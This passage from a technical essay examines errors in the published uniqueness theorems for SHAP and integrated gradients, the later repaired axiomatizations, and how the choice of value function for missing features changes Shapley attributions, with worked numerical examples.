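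Clinics usually check for fever and cough before they take a swab. An analyst who counts only the two orders that end with the swab credits the fever with 10 points. That is a reasonable measure of how much a fever check contributes as clinics use it. This way of assigning credit also has the three properties, but it isn't the Shapley value.

Fisher leaves open whether every method with these properties is a weighted average over orders. A small example shows that some are not. Take the Shapley values for any model and, whenever features 1 and 2 are both present, add 5 to the first feature's value and subtract 5 from the second's. The total stays the same, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because the same constant is added to both of the attributions being compared. But if the model ignores both features, they receive attributions of 5 and −5, which no average over orders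 could produce. So the three properties in Theorem 1 do not guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero. Young's theorem does guarantee this, but the derivation of the dummy property from strong monotonicity used symmetry.

### The faulty step

In their supplement, Lundberg and Lee try to derive symmetry from consistency. This is a large step because consistency compares one feature's attributions in two models, while symmetry compares two features' attributions in one model. Their proof swaps features $i$ and $j$ and assumes that the conclusion still holds after the swap. Van Batenburg locates the mistake just before the supplement's Equation 9 and points out that the swap is valid only if one already assumes symmetry.

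Fisher traces the error to the same equation, which requires that the names of the features not affect the explanation. Game theorists call this condition anonymity, and it is stronger than symmetry. The argument is therefore circular. For example, swapping the labels 1 and 2 in the game above leaves the game unchanged, since each feature is worth 1 alone. Under the fixed-order rule, the attributions remain 2 and 1, although the proof requires them to swap.

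### The repaired theorem

Adding symmetry as an axiom almost repairs Theorem 1, but van Batenburg found further problems in how the paper treats missing features.

One of them concerns symmetry. The supplement's definition doesn't specify whether it covers missing features, and if it does, the axioms contradict each other. Suppose feature 1 is present and feature 2 is missing. Let each be worth 1 alone and both together 2. Missingness gives feature 2 zero, so symmetry gives feature 1 zero too. But local accuracy requires the total to be 1, the value of feature 1 alone, so no method can satisfy all three. Van Batenburg's *restricted symmetry* avoids the conflict by comparing only present features, in coalitions of present features.

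Consistency needs a similar change. Its original condition must hold for every coalition, including those with features missing from the input. But the model's behavior with those features should be irrelevant to an explanation of this input. With *restricted consistency*, the condition must hold only for coalitions of present features. This condition is easier to meet, so the axiom applies to more pairs of models and requires more of a method.

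The formula in Theorem 1 also contains two mistakes. First, it divides by $M!$, where $M$ counts all features, present or not. Van Batenburg's example has three features, of which two are present. Each of the two is worth 1 alone, and together they are worth 2, so each should get 1. The printed formula gives them ½ each, for a total of 1 instead of 2. Second, the weights treat feature $i$ as if it were outside the coalition, although the rest of the formula counts it as a member. When every feature is present, one of the weights therefore contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. According to Fisher, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge a typo in this formula in their errata. Correcting the weights alone would still give ½ each in van Batenburg's example, so $M$ needs correcting too.

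With these corrections, the theorem is true. Let $A$ be the set of features present in the input. Exactly one explanation method satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. It gives missing features zero, and for each feature $i$ in $A$ it gives

$$\phi_i(f,x) = \sum_{S \subseteq A,\; i \in S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(|A|-|S|)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl(f_x(S) - f_x(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr).$$

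This is the Shapley value of a game played by the present features alone.

Van Batenburg's proof translates between models and games. Every model yields a game on $A$ in which a coalition $S$ is worth $f_x(S) - f_x(\varnothing)$. Conversely, if different coalitions correspond to different inputs, every game on $A$ comes from some model, because we can define a model that returns the required number for each coalition. Without that condition, the model might have to return two numbers for the same input. The thesis then shows that each restricted axiom for explanations matches one of Young's axioms for games, so uniqueness follows from Young's theorem.

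### How much the error matters

The repair doesn't change SHAP values, which have always been averages over all orders and satisfy symmetry. It also makes no difference to someone who would have accepted symmetry anyway, and Sundararajan and Najmi call symmetry "a natural requirement with obvious justification". Fisher is less sure that it suits model explanation. A business can subtract the cost of recruiting someone from what the team earns, so the order of recruitment hardly matters. But analysts can't subtract the price of a swab from a probability of infection, so they may have good reason to care about the order in which they obtain information. Whether or not symmetry is reasonable, anyone who uses the theorem has to assume it, although the 2017 paper presented it as a consequence of the other axioms.

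The error matters more when people use the theorem to argue against other methods. Lundberg and Lee concluded that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, but the fixed-order rule satisfies both. The corrected theorem shows only that a method whose attributions differ from the Shapley values for the same value function violates at least one of the four properties, which may be symmetry.

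*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), by Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee, calls the uniqueness result "strong motivation" for using SHAP values. It compares SHAP with the Saabas method, which follows an input down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), with Lundberg as lead author, argues that Saabas values do not average over all orders, therefore differ from SHAP values, "and so must violate consistency". This doesn't follow, because a method that adds features in one fixed order doesn't average over all orders either, yet it satisfies consistency.

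The conclusion about Saabas is still correct, but for a different reason. The method considers features in the order the tree splits on them, so the order can change when the model does. Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half, independently, have a cough. One tree splits on fever first and returns 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both, the expected output goes from 20 to 40 at the fever split and to 80 at the cough split, so the cough gets 40. Now add 10 points to the output for every patient with a cough, and let the new tree split on cough first. The expected output goes from 25 to 50 at the cough split, so the cough gets only 25, even though it now raises the model's output by 10 points more than before. An example like this proves the violation without a uniqueness theorem.

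Even the repaired theorem covers only exact Shapley values, which often take too long to compute. Hiraki and colleagues note that approximations to SHAP do not necessarily keep its theoretical properties. Deep SHAP, a fast variant for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, applies the Shapley value to one part of the network at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that computes the product of three features, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0. If the network computes $x_1x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, Deep SHAP attributes ¼ to $x_1$, ¼ to $x_2$ and ½ to $x_3$. If the network computes $x_2x_3$ first, the attributions are ½, ¼ and ¼. Both sets of attributions violate symmetry, and they differ although the two networks compute the same function.

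The history of the proof is also a reason for caution about premise 3. NIPS 2017, the conference that accepted the SHAP paper, has published its three reviews. One reviewer, who read the mathematics closely, found that an algorithm for the maximum of several inputs could give 3 to an input whose correct Shapley value was 0. This reviewer also called the proof behind KernelSHAP incomplete, and later recorded that the authors had corrected the issues. Another reviewer praised the paper's "detailed proofs". None of the three questioned the claim that symmetry is redundant. The published proof of the KernelSHAP theorem also has a gap, according to van Batenburg. The proof gives the empty and the full coalition a weight $c$ in the regression and lets $c$ grow without limit. It relies on the unproved assumption that the best fits then approach the best fit in the limit. Van Batenburg's proof avoids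 this step by requiring the regression to match the model exactly on those two coalitions.

By October 2025 the SHAP paper had more than 29,000 citations, according to van Batenburg. A lecture by Lee (2022) lists symmetry among the Shapley axioms, but the faulty version without it still circulates. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) repeats the theorem with only three properties, five years after Sundararajan and Najmi published their counterexample. The refutation takes only two features and a few subtractions, so most people who cited the theorem probably never checked it. Citations of the theorem should include symmetry among the axioms and rely on Young's proof or van Batenburg's, not on the 2017 supplement.

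## The uniqueness claim for integrated gradients and its repair

The uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients, like the one for SHAP, is false as first published. The SHAP theorem lacked one familiar axiom, but both steps of the argument for integrated gradients fail, and repairing it took axioms that don't appear in the 2017 paper.

### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients moves every feature from its baseline value $x'_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ at a steady rate, so that all features are a quarter of the way there at the same moment. Along the way it tracks how steeply the output $F$ responds to each feature. A feature's attribution is the distance it travels multiplied by the average slope:

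$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

In the credit example, let $a$ and $b$ take any value between 0 and 1. When both equal $t$, the slope of $10a + 20b + 20ab$ is $10 + 20t$ in $a$ and $20 + 20t$ in $b$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, these slopes average 20 and 30. Each feature changes by 1, so integrated gradients attributes 20 to the job and 30 to the savings. The Shapley values are the same here, but the two methods differ on other functions, such as the minimum of two inputs.

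For a real network, software sums the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, and to use more points if they don't.

### The derivation in the 2017 paper

The derivation starts by eliminating other methods with the axioms of sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity rules out the plain gradient, which gives a feature zero once the output has flattened out, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has at $x = 2$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity in this example. From $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full increase in the output.

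Implementation invariance rules out DeepLIFT. To show this, an appendix to the paper compares

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks return 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. For the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

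Plenty of methods pass both tests, so the paper narrows the field further. A *path method* adds up gradients in the same way but may follow any path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

For smooth functions, every path method satisfies completeness, because the small changes along any path add up to the total change. But how the total is divided among the features depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with $F = x_1x_2$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. If we draw the path in a square, with $x_1$ running across and $x_2$ running up, the attribution to $x_1$ is the area below the path and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so the two attributions are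 equal. A path that goes right and then up has no area below it, so the whole change is attributed to $x_2$.

Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper states that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The paper cites a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman for this instead of proving it. Theorem 1 states that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal attributions whenever swapping them never changes $F$ and they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

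The Shapley value also has all five properties, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. It averages over the $n!$ paths that switch one feature at a time, so the paper is consistent only if "path methods" in Proposition 2 includes averages over several paths.

### Friedman's theorem and functions that can fall

Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs. Suppose several towns build a water system together, town $i$ demands an amount $x_i$, and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands. The cost function is smooth, zero demand costs nothing, and extra demand never lowers the cost. The baseline is always zero demand, and no town's share is negative. Under these conditions, a rule for dividing the cost satisfies completeness, dummy and additivity exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths are *monotone*, meaning that no feature (here, a town's demand) reverses direction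 between its baseline and final values.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, by Daniel Lundstrom, Tianjian Huang and Meisam Razaviyayn, points out that neural networks need not meet any of these conditions. The ban on negative shares matters most. It is part of the cost-sharing setting, so it isn't one of Friedman's axioms, although his proof depends on it. A feature can lower a network's output, so attributions must sometimes be negative. Without the ban, nothing rules out a path that doubles back.

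For example, let $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and take a path that goes once around the unit square before going to the input. On each leg only one feature changes, and the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to that feature equals the value of the other feature.

| Leg | Added to $x_1$ | Added to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
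| (1,1) to (0,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |

This method satisfies all four axioms in Proposition 2. Its attributions add up to 1, the change in output. They depend only on gradients, and therefore only on the function. A feature that the function ignores has a slope of zero on every leg, so its attribution is zero. The method is linear because the gradient of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their gradients. But no average of monotone paths could produce the −1, because such paths only raise the two features, and raising either one never lowers $x_1x_2$ inside the square.

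So Proposition 2 is false if paths must be monotone, as they are in Friedman's theorem and in the 2017 paper's informal description, though the paper's formal definition omits the condition. The failure can be large, since each extra lap moves one more unit of attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$. After a hundred laps the attributions are −100 and 101, and the four axioms still hold.

Proposition 2 might still hold if we allow paths of any shape. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn conjecture that the four axioms characterize averages over paths of limited length, but they have neither a proof nor a counterexample. They restrict the length because an average over paths with more and more laps may have no finite value.

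They also correct a remark in the 2017 paper that completeness implies sensitivity. The implication holds for monotone path methods, where a feature that stays at its baseline value gets zero, but not in general. A rule that always assigns the entire change in output to the first feature satisfies completeness, but it gives the second feature zero even when only the second feature has changed.

Two other uniqueness claims, both published in 2020, fail for the same reason. One comes from Xu and colleagues, who integrate gradients along a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image. The other comes from Sundararajan and Najmi, in the paper that exposed the error in the SHAP theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi tried to write every attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems, so that theorems about cost sharing would apply to each problem. That works only if the method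 gives no negative shares in either problem. With a single feature, a method that reports the change in output with the wrong sign, $F(x') - F(x)$, has both properties that their reduction assumes, but it gives a negative share whenever costs rise.

The mistake is easy to make because economists treat rising costs and non-negative shares as part of the problem and state only the remaining requirements as axioms. A machine-learning researcher who copies only the axioms and the conclusion therefore omits some of the theorem's assumptions. Anyone borrowing the theorem needs to check which functions and methods its proof covers.

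### Symmetry and curved paths

The second step of the argument, from path methods to the straight line, has a different flaw. The 2017 proof starts with a path that is not straight and two features, one of which is ahead of the other for part of the path. It constructs a function that treats the two features alike and changes only on that part. The path method gives the features different attributions, which violates symmetry.

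The argument works when the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. But the symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal baseline values and equal input values. Lerma and Lucas noticed that nothing forces the path to be straight for features with different values.

In their 2025 paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for features between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

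The method preserves symmetry because two features with the same start and the same end always have equal values along the path. Other features can cover their distances at different rates. For $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, ½)$, the first feature has covered half its distance at $t = ½$, and the second about 84%. The integrals give 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each. Both methods use a single monotone path and preserve symmetry, so Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper is false.

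Lerma and Lucas call their own curved path artificial and see no reason to use such a path without some justification. That is sensible, but a preference for simple paths does not prove that only one path will work.

A stronger symmetry axiom doesn't close the gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered requiring that, for functions that treat two features alike, swapping the features' values in both the input and the baseline also swaps their attributions. A method still meets this requirement if it takes a detour for one pair of input and baseline, the mirrored detour for the mirrored pair, and the straight line for all other pairs.

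### Non-negative attributions and changes of units

*A Rigorous Study* repairs the first step by turning Friedman's unstated condition into an axiom. This axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. The path with laps violates it because $x_1$ gets an attribution of −1 even though $x_1x_2$ never falls as the features move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

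With this axiom added, the theorem holds for smooth models: a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. To prove this, we first shift and flip the axes so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases. The model may still decrease in places, so we add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to both the sum and the linear function. By linearity, we can then subtract the linear function's attributions from the sum's to get the attributions for the original model.

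Many methods satisfy these four axioms, including integrated gradients, the Shapley value and the rule that adds features in one fixed order. To single out integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add *affine scale invariance*, which requires attributions to stay the same when we change a feature's units and adjust the model to match. For example, converting a model and its data from Fahrenheit to Celsius shouldn't change the temperature's attribution.

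The curved path above fails this test. Suppose we measure $x_2$ in units half as large, so that its value is 1 instead of ½ and the adjusted model computes $x_1x_2/2$. Both features now go from 0 to 1, so the path becomes straight and the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

Affine scale invariance requires a path method to use the same shape of path for every input and baseline, stretched to fit. When all features go from 0 to 1, symmetry requires them to move in step, so the path is the diagonal. Stretching the diagonal always gives a straight line, so integrated gradients is the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies both axioms.

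The restriction to a single path still matters, because the Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for a single path on the grounds that it takes the least computation. That is a good practical reason, but it is unrelated to how well a method explains a model, so it gives premise 2 little support.

### Characterizations without the single-path condition

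Three other theorems in the 2025 paper drop the restriction, and each needs a new axiom to replace it.

One is *proportionality*. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to the feature's value. The idea comes from pooled investments, where each investor should receive a share proportional to what they put in if the return depends only on the total. Proportionality excludes the Shapley value, which for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input $(1,2)$ gives 10 and 17 instead of 9 and 18.

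The proof also uses a cost-sharing theorem, published by Friedman and Hervé Moulin in 1999, but this time it meets the theorem's conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first consider only zero baselines and functions that never decrease, where non-decreasing positivity ensures that no attribution is negative. They apply the theorem to this case, then use linearity and affine scale invariance to extend the result to other functions and baselines.

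Another replacement is *symmetric monotonicity*, which compares attributions per unit of distance travelled. If the slope for feature $i$ in model $F$ is never steeper than the slope for feature $j$ in model $G$, then $i$ must not get a higher attribution per unit in $F$ than $j$ gets in $G$. If the two slopes are equal everywhere, the inequality holds in both directions, so the attributions per unit must be equal. A feature that equals its baseline value must get zero attribution.

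Together with dummy and completeness, this axiom determines the attributions in the earlier example, $F = x_1x_2$ at $(1,½)$. The slope of $F$ in $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the function $G = x_2^2/2$ has the same slope in $x_2$. Since $G$ ignores $x_1$, dummy and completeness give its whole value of ⅛ to $x_2$, which is ¼ per unit because $x_2$ changes by ½. By the axiom, $x_1$ must also get ¼ per unit in $F$, and since it changes by 1, its attribution is ¼. Completeness leaves the other ¼ for $x_2$. The full proof repeats this argument for every product of powers, uses linearity to cover polynomials, and then approximates other smooth functions by polynomials.

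The last theorem requires that for those products of powers, known as monomials, each feature's share be proportional to its exponent. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ must get 100/101 of the output, whereas the Shapley value splits the output evenly. A continuity axiom extends the rule to functions that have a Taylor series, which is an expansion into infinitely many monomials. The theorem also needs linearity, which the paper's summary table includes but the formal statement omits. Without linearity, a method could follow the rule for single monomials and assign zero to every feature for all other functions.

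The table shows which axioms each characterization uses.

| Axiom | Single path | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Monomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Completeness | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Dummy | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Non-decreasing positivity | ✓ | ✓ | for kinks | |
| One monotone path | ✓ | | | |
| Symmetry | ✓ | | | |
| Affine scale invariance | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Proportionality | | ✓ | | |
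| Symmetric monotonicity | | | ✓ | |
| Shares follow exponents | | | | ✓ |
| Continuity for Taylor series | | | | ✓ |

Smooth functions don't need the non-decreasing positivity axiom. Networks with kinks need either that axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares small steps instead of slopes.

Linearity is the only axiom on all four lists, so someone who rejects it has no reason to accept any of these theorems as an argument for integrated gradients. Rejecting any other axiom leaves at least one theorem available. For example, someone who finds proportionality odd for pixels can still rely on symmetric monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves write that proportionality seems, at first glance, more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

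### Networks with kinks

The proofs begin with *analytic* functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Many networks are not analytic because they use ReLU or take maximums, which create abrupt changes in slope. The 2025 paper extends all the characterizations except the one based on monomials to feed-forward networks built from analytic layers and ReLU. This includes networks that take maximums, because $\max(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$.

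Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend a proof to such a network by approximating the network with analytic functions whose slopes in one feature lie just below its own. Non-decreasing positivity and linearity then imply that the feature's attribution is at least its integrated gradients value. Approximations with slopes just above the network's show that the attribution is also at most that value, so the two are equal.

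This works only where integrated gradients is defined. It can be undefined when the line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink of the network, even though kinks take up no volume in the input space. A line that only crosses kinks causes no problem. For example, the two inputs of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ are equal everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the function has no partial derivatives there to integrate. Such ties can arise in practice, since two pixels of equal brightness stay equal all the way from a black baseline.

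The attributions are unstable even near the kink. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of the maximum to $x_1$ at $(1, 0.99)$ and to $x_2$ at $(0.99, 1)$. *A Rigorous Study* proves that the rate at which the attributions change with the input is bounded if the gradient changes at a bounded rate, but may be unbounded in networks with kinks.

Kinks also undermine the 2017 proof of completeness. The proof assumes only that the function is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere, and Lerma and Lucas show that this is not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a curve that rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 at almost every point. Adding up the slopes therefore gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions of limited steepness that also have a derivative at almost every point of the path itself. The maximum has limited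 steepness everywhere, but it fails the second condition when the path runs along the diagonal, where it has no derivative.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that the kinks don't distort the attributions elsewhere. They replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as its sharpness increases. If no segment of the straight line lies on a kink, the attributions for the smoothed network approach those for the original.

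Using the same limit to fill in the missing value for the maximum would break implementation invariance. Smoothing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ gives each feature ½. Applying ReLU a second time, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$, doesn't change the function, but smoothing then gives the features ⅓ and ⅔. Premise 3 therefore holds for integrated gradients only on the inputs where the method is defined.

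### Rival paths

Researchers have kept proposing other paths, partly because integrating along the straight line often highlights irrelevant pixels. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) lets the path depend on the model. At each step, the method moves only the tenth or so of pixels with the smallest gradients, to avoid steep regions. It satisfies completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and symmetry.

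Kapishnikov and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict the uniqueness of integrated gradients, because the straight line preserves symmetry for every function, while their path is designed for one function at a time. The repaired theorems support this, since they concern methods that use the same path, or the same average of paths, for all models. Designing the path for each function means that linearity is no longer guaranteed, because the path for a sum of two models may differ from the path for either one.

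In their tests, the guided path often matched human annotations better than the straight line. On photographs classified by an Inception network, it scored 0.712 against 0.655, where 1 is a perfect match. On retina scans it scored 0.619 against 0.833, but its score rose to 0.863 when they forced it to return to the straight line at 20 points. As in the cabbage butterfly example, a good match with annotations doesn't show which pixels the network used.

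Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, make a rival uniqueness claim. They object that completeness allows a large positive attribution and a large negative one to cancel out, and they propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i(x)| = |F(x) - F(x')|.$$

They claim that exactly one path-based method satisfies the axiom, one whose path avoids steep regions of the model. But they state the axiom for all continuously differentiable functions, and no path method can satisfy it in that form. The claim therefore fails for a different reason than the 2017 theorem, whose axioms several methods satisfied. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path gives attributions of 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 2, although the output is the same at the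 baseline and the input.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) take a more modest approach in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, proving uniqueness for a given path and justifying the path separately. They assume that a feature's attribution depends only on how much that feature changes the output at each point along the path. The path integral is then the only rule that also satisfies completeness, linearity, a form of the dummy axiom and some technical conditions.

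For the path, Zhang and colleagues use the optimal transport of random reference points onto the distribution of real data, which moves the points as little as possible overall. In the ideal case every point travels in a straight line, so the result is integrated gradients with a separate baseline for each input. They call this path canonical only relative to that transport problem and don't claim that it beats other paths in general. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat the path as a modelling choice, along with the value function and the baseline.

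Lundstrom and Razaviyayn don't draw the strong reading from the repaired theorems either. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and they note that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. In their view, axioms such as proportionality and symmetric monotonicity indicate the contexts in which integrated gradients is preferable, and another method may be preferable in contexts that call for other properties.

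## What the theorem takes as given: representing a missing feature

Shapley's theorem determines how to divide a total once every coalition has a value. In a cooperative game those values are part of the problem, but a machine-learning model doesn't come with them. To get them, someone has to decide how to represent a missing feature, and premise 4 (that the theorem is about the model we want explained) depends on that decision. Sarpong and Commey consider this decision to be often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

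### Three ways to leave a feature out

Let $x$ be the input we want to explain, $S$ the set of features we treat as known, and $\bar S$ the rest. Most methods use one of three value functions:

- *Baseline* (the rule in the credit example so far): take the unknown features from one reference input $x'$, so that $v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S})$.
- *Marginal*: take them from many randomly drawn inputs $X$ and average the results, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S;\, X_{\bar S})]$.
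- *Conditional*: average the model's output over only those inputs that share the known values, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

As before, we then subtract $v(\varnothing)$. Many papers call the marginal choice "interventional" and the conditional choice "observational".

The earlier credit score, $10a + 20b + 20ab$, illustrates the difference. Suppose 40% of applicants have both a job and savings, 40% have neither, 10% have only a job and 10% have only savings. For an applicant who has both, the table shows the average score when neither, one or both features are known, followed by the Shapley values.

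| Choice | Nothing known | Job known | Savings known | Both known | Job gets | Savings get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (neither) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Marginal | 23 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 11 | 16 |
| Conditional | 23 | 42 | 44 | 50 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

If we know only that the applicant has a job, the marginal choice draws savings from all applicants. Half of them have savings, so the average of 50 and 10 is 30. The conditional choice draws savings only from applicants with jobs, 80% of whom have savings, so the average is 42. The Shapley values in each of the three rows satisfy every axiom for that row's game, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

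The marginal and conditional choices agree if the features are independent. The marginal choice has two versions, because we can draw the unknown features together from one person or separately from different people. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with $f = x_1x_2$, where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 if we draw the features together and 0.25 if we draw them separately, so the attributions at $(1,1)$ add up to 0.5 or 0.75, respectively.

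### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi also show that the conditional choice can credit a feature that the model never uses. Their data have two features, $x$ and $y$, and the model returns $y^2$. Nearly all cases are split equally between $(1,1)$, with output 1, and $(1,2)$, with output 4. The case $(5,5)$, with output 25, is very rare. The average output is therefore about 2.5.

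Suppose we want to explain the rare case. Anyone who learns that $x = 5$ can infer that $y = 5$ too, because $x$ is 1 in every other case. The conditional values are

$$v(\varnothing) \approx 2.5, \qquad v(x) = v(y) = v(xy) = 25.$$

Whichever feature comes first adds 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 11.25, even though the model does not use $x$. Under the marginal choice, fixing $x$ at 5 does not change the distribution of $y$, so $x$ gets 0 and $y$ gets 22.5.

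This example does not violate the dummy axiom, which the Shapley value provably satisfies. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Shapley's axiom concerns the value function. There, $x$ is not a dummy, because adding it to the empty coalition raises the value from 2.5 to 25. It is a dummy only in the model. Two different requirements share the name "dummy", and the theorem guarantees only the one about the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi agree that their examples do not contradict the earlier theorems. The example therefore counts against premise 4, not premise 3.

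The same distinction applies to symmetry. Suppose the model returns $x + y$, the features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2. If $x$ is 2 for 90% of people and $y$ is 2 for 10%, then at $(2,2)$ the attributions are 0.1 for $x$ and 0.9 for $y$, under both the marginal and the conditional choice. They differ because the game is not symmetric in the two features, even though the model is. Sundararajan and Najmi count the unequal attributions as a failure of symmetry, because they judge symmetry by the model. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible, because $y$ is further from its average and so does more to explain why the output is unusual.

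Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $100x + y$ and the cases $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally common. If $y$ rises from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1, the output rises from 100 to 101, but the attribution to $y$ falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only when $x = 1$, so knowing that $y = 0$ raises the expected output.

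### Does linearity fail?

Sundararajan and Najmi claim that the conditional choice also violates linearity. They add a second model, which returns $x$, to the one that returns $y^2$. For $(5,5)$ the summed model returns 30 and its average output is about 3.5, so each feature gets half of 26.5, or 13.25. They then compute the attribution to $y$ in each model separately and get 22.5 for $y^2$ and 0 for $x$, which add up to 22.5 rather than 13.25.

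The mismatch arises from treating each of the two models as having only one feature. If both features take part in every game, $y$ gets 11.25 in the first model. In the second model the output is 5 and the average is 1, so each feature gets 2. The total for $y$ is $11.25 + 2 = 13.25$, as linearity requires. Linearity always holds when the features and the data stay the same, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

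They also report large failures of linearity in an ensemble of two small decision trees. By the same reasoning, these failures can occur only if the list of features or the data differ between the trees and the ensemble. That can easily happen in practice, since a small tree uses few features and an analyst may explain it using only those.

The list of features is therefore another choice that the theorem takes as given. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider what happens when a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the bank records savings in two columns. Under the conditional choice, the job got 12.5 and savings got 14.5 when there was one savings column. With two, the job comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 19, and it adds 6 in the rest, so it now gets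 10.3. Each savings column gets 8.3. The job now ranks highest instead of lowest, although every applicant's score is unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason if only one of them includes a harmless feature that duplicates a sensitive one. They also discuss a remedy by Frye and colleagues, which counts only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. This method gives zero to a feature that is a redundant effect of another, but it drops the symmetry axiom and requires the analyst to know which features cause which.

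The next table shows which properties of the model carry over to its attributions.

| Property | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused feature gets zero | yes | yes | only if features are independent |
| Attributions add up across models with the same features | yes | yes | yes |
| Interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions | if their baseline values are equal | if the data treat them alike | if the data treat them alike |
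| Raising a feature never lowers its attribution if it never lowers the output | yes | yes | no |
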